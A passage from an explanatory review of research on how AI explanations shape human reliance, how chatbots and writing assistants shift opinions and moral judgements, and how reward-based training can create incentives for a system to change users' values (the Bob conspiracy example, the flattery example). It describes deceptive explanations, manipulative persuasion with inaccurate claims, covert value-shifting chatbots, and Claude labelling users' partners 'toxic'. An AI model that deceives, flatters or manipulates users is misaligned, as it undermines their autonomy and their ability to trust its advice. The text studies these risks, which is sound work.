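Unlike Barron and Fries, researchers who test AI systems often find that explanations increase agreement with the system's advice. Whether people benefit from this depends on how often the system is right and whether they can check its output.

### Agreement and good judgement

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. People can follow more advice without relying on it more appropriately, because some of the additional advice they follow may be wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance.

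Suppose Maya asks the route assistant 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road is open, and it gets 75 right. She has her own opinion on each question, so she follows only 50 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones. She also overrides the other 10 wrong answers, so she is right 60 times. The assistant then starts giving reasons, and she follows it 75 times out of 100 instead of 65. The table shows three ways this could happen.

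| | Right advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice followed (of 25) | Total agreement | Maya's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 50 | 15 | 65 | 60 |
| Reasons make her agree more across the board | 57 | 18 | 75 | 64 |
| Reasons help her spot errors | 67 | 8 | 75 | 84 |
| Reasons hide errors from her | 52 | 23 | 75 | 54 |

Agreement rises from 65 to 75 in all three cases, so a researcher who measured only agreement could not tell whether the explanations helped or harmed Maya. Accuracy can also mislead. When Maya agrees more often with both good and bad advice, she gets four more answers right because the assistant is right more often than she is, even though she is no better at telling good advice from bad. To find out whether explanations improve her judgement, a researcher has to look separately at what she does when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

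In an influential early test, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was correct. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues concluded that AI advice improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations brought no measurable further benefit. Many explanations at the time were lists of rules or of the features that had mattered most to a prediction. Large language models can now write a fluent paragraph of reasons for almost any answer, and newer experiments test the effect of such explanations.

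### More agreement without better error-catching

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 German used-car listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each listing, and half the participants also saw its reasons. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the model agreed with a panel of three car experts 75% of the time.

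Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. When the model was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore came from people agreeing with the model more often, as in the second row of Maya's table. A buyer who wants to avoid overpaying may not care where the gain came from. But even the best of the four groups was right only 66.9% of the time, and following all the advice would have scored 75%.

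Half the participants also saw two further verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. When these verdicts matched, participants who saw them followed right advice more often than those who didn't (80.0% compared with 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). They seem to have treated the match as confirmation, but the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, and both verdicts came from the same model. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

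Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people follow the system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

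Reliance was highest with the neutral explanations, although the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone, so someone watching for overtly persuasive language would miss the wording that influenced people most. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and participants who read them took longer to decide.

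Accuracy hardly differed between the four groups, although participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A follow-up analysis found that the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain the similar accuracy.

Explanations had a similar effect on people doing real work. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should go forward in a competition for health projects. They made some decisions without AI, some with only GPT-4's recommendation, and some with its recommendation and reasons.

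Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the model recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions than people working alone. But giving reasons increased compliance without further improving the decisions. Evaluators agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, so they may have taken a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation was sound. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the explanations led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. This could do a lot of harm to a competition meant to find new ideas, even if the average quality of its decisions stayed the same.

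### Reasons for a wrong answer

The harm from a convincing explanation is easiest to see when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), 623 people without medical training were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the system's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

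| Change in accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, and heat maps and similar images had an intermediate effect. People who read the written explanations were the most accurate overall, but the differences in accuracy between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

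The written explanations helped overall because the system was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the system was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate system, the explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time. A hospital or an app maker could therefore make the same style of explanation harmful just by using it with a worse model.

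The explanations rarely included invented symptoms. In one case, the system misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, and the mole did look uneven, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

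Explanations can also support a deliberate falsehood. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early language model.

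A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, and it doesn't necessarily mean that lies are better arguments, because honest feedback may often have matched what people already believed, leaving them less to revise.

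Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the label would not have followed even if the explanation had been true. When explanations supported false headlines, participants' ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, which is about as much as explanations had raised ratings overall. When explanations argued against true headlines, invalid ones were not significantly weaker than valid ones. People noticed some gaps in the reasoning, but checking the logic does not protect them against a valid argument from false premises.

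Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to the deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. However, self-rated knowledge may not reflect real knowledge well, and doctors looking at skin conditions fared better.

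### When a user can check

Several experiments have found that explanations do help people catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

In five studies, 731 participants had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Solving a large maze takes a while, but checking a highlighted path takes only a moment. In difficult mazes, explanations that highlighted a path reduced overreliance compared with giving the answer alone. Explanations helped less when they were hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

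The same reasoning applies to Maya's ferry trip. The assistant recommends the valley road, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is wrong, which would add 13 minutes to her trip. The expected loss from trusting it is 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 minutes. Comparing all three roads herself would take ten minutes, so she shouldn't do it. But suppose the assistant explains that the valley bridge has reopened, and she can check a live camera on the bridge in one minute. If the recommendation is wrong, the camera will reliably show it. She should look, because checking takes less time than the 2.6 minutes she can expect to save.

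An explanation can make errors easier to find but also make people less inclined to look for them. If the assistant's account of the bridge is so fluent that Maya lowers her estimate of the chance of an error to 5%, her expected loss from not checking drops to 0.65 minutes, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worth it.

In a study of 27 students solving visual puzzles, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that students became more confident but not more accurate after seeing an explanation. The students answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

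Cohen and colleagues then compared different kinds of help on two tasks, visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and the AI system was right on six out of ten questions. Nothing added to the system's answer made a significant difference on the puzzles, but explanations written by a language model made a large difference on the logic questions.

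| LSAT questions | AI answer only | AI answer with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

More agreement alone could not have produced this result, because the students also caught more errors. They were the only group in the LSAT study to beat the AI system's own score of 60%. One plausible reason is that the explanations were easier to check. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the passage it is about, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual puzzle back into shapes before checking it. However, the two tasks also used different models and different explanations, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause. The quality of the explanation probably matters too. With explanations written by human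 experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' work, accuracy on the LSAT questions was only 55.5%. Even with the better explanations, students left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

In the used-car experiment, by contrast, the explanations gave participants little to check because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, they described how the model had reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car. The investors in Barron and Fries's study could see the company's record, which may be why they could resist explanations that fitted it very badly.

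Knowledge also makes advice easier to check. Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Right advice greatly improved the physicians' accuracy, and wrong advice hardly affected it, even when a written explanation came with it. The lead author, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, said that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them. For example, a physician who reads that a rash is typical of Lyme disease can compare it with other cases, while a layperson may have only the explanation to go on.

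This evidence of resistance is weaker than it looks. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to see whether expertise mattered. A larger share of the students than of the physicians was "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But that measure also counts people who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the photographs it got wrong. Even among the physicians, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion with a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they made their own diagnosis first.

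Written explanations also raised the physicians' accuracy less than the prediction alone did (by 17.7 points against 25.8), though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did improve the match between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague. For laypeople, the explanations made that match worse when the AI was wrong.

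Specialists may benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI support alone and 82.7% accurate when it included explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An average gain of this size could come from catching more errors or from agreeing more often with a good system.

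An explanation that is easy to check doesn't help if people don't check it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. In most groups, the suggestion came with an explanation. Participants spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of the participants who reached that test failed it.

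The participants' haste was partly sensible, because the hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with what they had already chosen. People took longer when the AI disagreed with them, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. But people who read explanations only when the system disagrees with them will miss any error they share with it.

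### Deference on questions of fact and judgement

In most of these experiments, the system's mistakes did not serve any objective of its own. The car-pricing model gained nothing by calling a price reasonable, and the melanoma system gained nothing from false alarms. When people follow mistakes like these, the resulting losses may partly cancel out, as when one buyer overpays and another passes up a bargain. A system with its own objective could make every mistake in its own favour. If people already follow much of its wrong advice, it would not need to be unusually persuasive to benefit.

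Nearly all the tasks also had a right answer. A layperson who mistook a melanoma for a mole because of the AI wanted to identify cancer before and after reading the explanation. She deferred to the system about a fact, and her final values need not have changed. Danry and colleagues measured beliefs directly, but these were also factual beliefs, about whether headlines were true.

The health competition is a partial exception, because evaluators had to apply subjective criteria as well as factual ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier paper on the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, found that the AI's reasons made no difference to how often evaluators followed it when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on a factual criterion. The reasons did matter when it recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, where evaluators had the least to check them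 against. Evaluators who saw the reasons followed those recommendations 12 percentage points more often than evaluators who saw only the recommendation, and this held for both experts and non-experts. Evaluators who looked more closely at the AI's factual objections were also more likely to override them, especially when it had given reasons.

Even this evidence does not establish that anyone's values changed. An evaluator who rejects a proposal as insufficiently innovative may have adopted the AI's idea of innovation, or she may have kept her own and trusted the AI to apply it. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking her to judge new proposals without the AI and checking whether her standards had changed.

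## Evidence that AI systems change opinions and values

The evaluators in the health competition had criteria to apply, even if some were subjective. Other experiments ask people about taxes, the death penalty or moral dilemmas, where researchers have no answer key. Most of these experiments measure attitudes to policies, which mix beliefs with values. Someone who turns against a tax may have learned something about its effects or may have come to care less about what it pays for.

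### Political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did.

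The models were most persuasive when they gave people facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

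The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62% when it was told to rely on facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

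This pattern suggests that the models persuaded people mainly by changing their beliefs. But people rated only their agreement with a policy, so their ratings can't show how much of the shift came from beliefs and how much from values.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

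Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 paper, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 2026 paper also measured behaviour. After talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude gave about 15 pence more on average. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. If the conversations had permanently made people care more about the charity, they would probably have given more the second time too.

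In both papers, the researchers assigned the conclusions that the models argued for. The models had made no recommendations of their own to explain, and the participants had not come to them for help with a decision.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

A system can also influence opinions while doing something the user asked for. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and shifted their answers to a later survey about social media.

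Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. People wrote with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and their answers in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

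The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci called this surprising, because warnings and debriefings can protect people against misinformation. Barron and Fries got a similar result when they told investors about their advisers' incentives, although those investors did become more sceptical.

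Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same side did. The assistant was neither explaining a decision nor openly arguing a case. The researchers think people came to hold views they had partly written themselves. If so, this influence does not depend on good reasons, and checking an assistant's reasons would not protect the user from it.

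These experiments also measured attitudes to policies. Views on the death penalty probably depend more on values than views on standardised testing do, but they can also depend on whether someone thinks executions deter murder. Participants completed the surveys straight after writing, so the experiments cannot show whether their new attitudes lasted.

### Moral advice

Moral dilemmas come closer to testing values because the researcher can state all the relevant facts. In the bridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to an experiment they had published in 2023. In the original, 63% of people who read ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger thought it was right to do so, compared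 with 25% of those who read its advice against pushing.

For the new experiment, the researchers deleted ChatGPT's reasons from half the transcripts and left only its verdict. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source.

| People who thought it right to push the stranger | Advice with reasons | Advice without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advised pushing | 70% | 77% |
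| ChatGPT advised against pushing | 27% | 23% |

ChatGPT's advice had a large effect on people's verdicts, but adding reasons to it had no significant further effect. People who followed the advice did find it more plausible when it came with reasons (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a painful dilemma are glad of any advice that gets them out of it, which would explain the verdicts without any change in values. The experiment can't show whether values changed, because people gave their verdict only once, just after reading the advice.

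Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read altruistic advice, whether they thought the adviser was an AI system or a philosopher. In a second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot, then saw its advice and answered again. For half of them, the chatbot had earlier given absurd advice, such as suggesting interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants thought much less of the chatbot than the others did, but followed its advice on the dilemma just as much.

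A third experiment compared advice given with good reasons, no reasons and patently bad reasons. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, and bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. People apparently check whether advice is ridiculous but give it little credit for being well argued.

The laptop advice also contained predictions. In the selfish version, the uncle would probably understand, and in the altruistic version, his gratitude would bring more joy than the money. A reader who found either prediction convincing could change her answer without caring any more or less about promises. This is less likely in the bridge dilemma.

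In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did find that people conformed more to a supposed AI system when it gave a sentence or two of philosophical justification. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas. The AI system, actually a set of recordings that a researcher played, gave unconventional answers to 12 of them. When it gave reasons, its influence was similar to that of six actors who all gave the same answer on a video call. But in the group with the actors, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with only 2.6% in the group whose AI system gave reasons, so participants in the AI group were not just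 saying what was expected of them.

This result is less reliable than the ones it contradicts. Each group had only about 40 people, and the description of the main measure is confusing. Venerina and colleagues say they measured conformity by how close participants' answers were to answers derived from the control group, even though they had chosen the system's answers to contradict that group. The number of dilemmas may explain the result, if it is real. People may stop trusting a system that gives 12 strange answers without explanation, whereas Krügel and colleagues' participants saw only one piece of advice.

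### A moral shift that lasted two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured moral judgements before and after a conversation, and again two weeks later. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager's decision to promote a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. Forty-seven returned for the follow-up.

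| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them.

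The weak point is how the researchers chose which way the chatbot would argue. It argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, even without any persuasion. The neutral conversations don't fully control for this, because they also covered acts that people had rated near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled the problem out, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided it.

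The ratings also don't fully support the claim in the title. People rated the same acts they had discussed, so they may have changed their view of the manager without changing their view of nepotism. Their ratings of the other acts hardly changed, which suggests the effect was limited to particular cases. However, some participants heard arguments in both directions, and the effects could have cancelled out. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. Because the chatbot always argued its case in conversation, the experiment can't show whether a verdict without arguments would have had the same effect.

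### Value judgements in real conversations

Outside experiments, people often ask AI systems to make judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "value judgment distortion potential", where a user hands moral judgements over to the system. In moderate cases, users regularly treat Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are good people. In severe cases, they hand over their moral judgement systematically and may say that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

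Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases. Their closer analysis covered 7,883 moderate and severe cases, or about 0.5% of the sample if all of them came from the same one.

In these cases, users nearly always asked for Claude's judgement and rarely argued with it. They most often asked it to judge someone in their lives, such as a partner, or their own behaviour. Claude often did so, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Because Claude was giving its own opinion, these conversations are closer to a user asking for advice than the persuasion experiments are.

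Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had formed distorted beliefs or acted against their own values. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. In some of the latter, users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted.

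That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the method relied on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted Claude's view of her marriage will probably regard it as her own, so she sees nothing to complain about. The method is therefore less likely to detect a change in values when the change is more complete.

### How to test for a change in values

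An experiment could address the question directly by giving everyone the same facts, varying the system's objective, and measuring people's values again after they stop using the system. Suppose researchers recruit drivers like Maya and show every driver the same travel times, scenery points and landslip risks for several pairs of roads. Each driver's choices reveal how much weight they give to scenery.

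The researchers then assign each driver at random to one of two assistants. One counts a scenery point as 0.2 minutes and recommends the motorway, and the other counts it as three minutes and recommends the coast road. Half the drivers with each assistant see only its recommendation, and the other half also see its reasons. A month later, everyone chooses between new pairs of roads without any help. The results might look like this:

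| Average weight on scenery after a month | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant favoured the motorway | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Assistant favoured the coast road | 1.05 | 1.15 |

With bare recommendations, the two assistants' users end up 0.10 minutes per point apart. With reasons, they end up 0.30 apart, so the reasons add 0.20. Random assignment makes the two sets of users alike at the start, on average. Anything that affects both equally, such as the passing of time or answering the questions, doesn't change the difference between them.

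The group given no reasons matters because choosing can itself change preferences, as Kanwal and Tran note. A driver who takes the motorway because an assistant recommended it might care less about scenery afterwards, even if the assistant never mentioned scenery.

Drivers' beliefs may change even when the researchers state the facts, because drivers may take a surprising recommendation as a sign that the assistant knows something they don't, as Maya did at the start. The researchers would have to say that the assistant has no other information, then ask everyone to estimate the landslip risk again. They would also have to keep factual claims, such as that sea views make driving less tiring, out of the assistant's reasons. And they would need separate groups for an assistant that explains its own decision ("I count a scenery point as twelve seconds") and one that argues a case ("serious people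 don't drive an extra twenty minutes for a view").

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose drivers' weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it if reasons widen the gap by 0.1. With the usual 5% significance threshold, each of the four groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² ÷ 0.1² = 784 people

Measuring weights beforehand reduces this number. If people's earlier and later weights correlate at 0.7, about 400 per group would be enough. That is still 1,600 people in total, before allowing for those who don't come back after a month.

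The experiment also raises an ethical problem because it tries to change what people care about. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo its effect, so researchers can't count on a debriefing to restore participants' values. This is a reason to start with something minor, like scenery.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full, but the studies of moral advice contain parts of it.

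| | Judgements before and after | Facts fixed | Direction of advice random | Reasons compared with bare advice | Follow-up after weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landes and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Venerina and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

In all four studies, the researchers decided what the system would recommend or argue for, rather than giving it an objective and letting its advice follow from that, as happens with a route assistant. Landes and colleagues' design is the easiest to extend. It would need dilemmas that settle how the uncle will react, new dilemmas to show whether people's judgements have changed more generally, and a second round of questions a few weeks later.

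## Why training can reward changing the user

In the experiments on opinions and values, researchers told the system which way to push. A system could also learn to push without being told to, if its training rewards it based on how users respond and users who have changed respond in ways that earn more reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues worked out when this happens in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

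### A decision process in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Training looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns the most reward in total. A fixed reward function assumes that what the person wants never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

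- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether the coast road is open;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ;
- A, the actions the system can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for each step as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. If θ is the weight Maya gives to scenery, the remark about serious people is an action that moves θ from 1 towards 0.2, and she would judge the same drive differently at each value of θ.

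A cognitive state can also include beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in reward, but their framework leaves this open because current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably separate the two. To study values alone, a researcher would have to put Maya's estimate of the landslip risk in s and the weight she gives scenery in θ.

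Reward influence is a change in what a person values that would not have happened without the system. The comparison is with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. A policy π influences the person's reward if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

where H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. If Maya would have tired of sea views at the same rate anyway, the assistant has not influenced her. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

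This definition includes side effects, because the system doesn't have to intend or represent the change. To apply it, someone has to decide what counts as inaction, which is difficult for a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one example, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At each step, the system either shows him this content or does nothing, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state he rates being shown the content at −100, but once the system has influenced him, he rates it at +100.

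Suppose the system counts each step as Bob feels about it at the time, and doing nothing earns zero. If it shows him the content at every one of n steps, its total is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

With a horizon of one step, influencing Bob loses 100, and with two steps it breaks even. With any longer horizon, the best policy is to influence him at every step, although he would have objected at the start.

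Training can reward a recommendation system for turning a user into a conspiracy theorist even if nobody wrote that goal into the objective. Systems that use reinforcement learning are typically rewarded for total clicks or other signs of engagement, and each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Training therefore rewards changing users' states of mind in ways that produce more clicks, just as it rewards finding better videos.

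Adding up the ratings of Bob's different selves assumes that they share a common scale. A rating of −100 may understate how much Bob minds the first exposure. If he foresaw years as a conspiracy theorist, he could rate it at minus a million. But the influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much depends on that assumption. At first, doing nothing earns the system a reward of 5 and influencing the person earns 0. Once the person has been influenced, these rewards rise to 25 and 20. Flattery could work like this if flattered users rate everything more highly but would still rather not be flattered, whichever state they are in. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing the person at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the system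 does best by repeatedly doing something the person never prefers.

### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case is an instance of a more general pattern, in which a system pays once to change someone and collects the benefit for as long as it keeps counting. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simple kind of process. It has finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, and the person can't return to the original one after the influence. (Bob can go back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him.)

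Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. The person starts at s₀ and θ₀, and the influence moves her to s₁ and θ₁. Suppose there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π′ that never influences her. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences her. Getting her to θ₁ takes a fixed number of steps and has a fixed cost, while the gain of more than ε per step keeps growing with the horizon, so it eventually outweighs any cost.

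Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is slow to bring reward, but it can also hide the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations.

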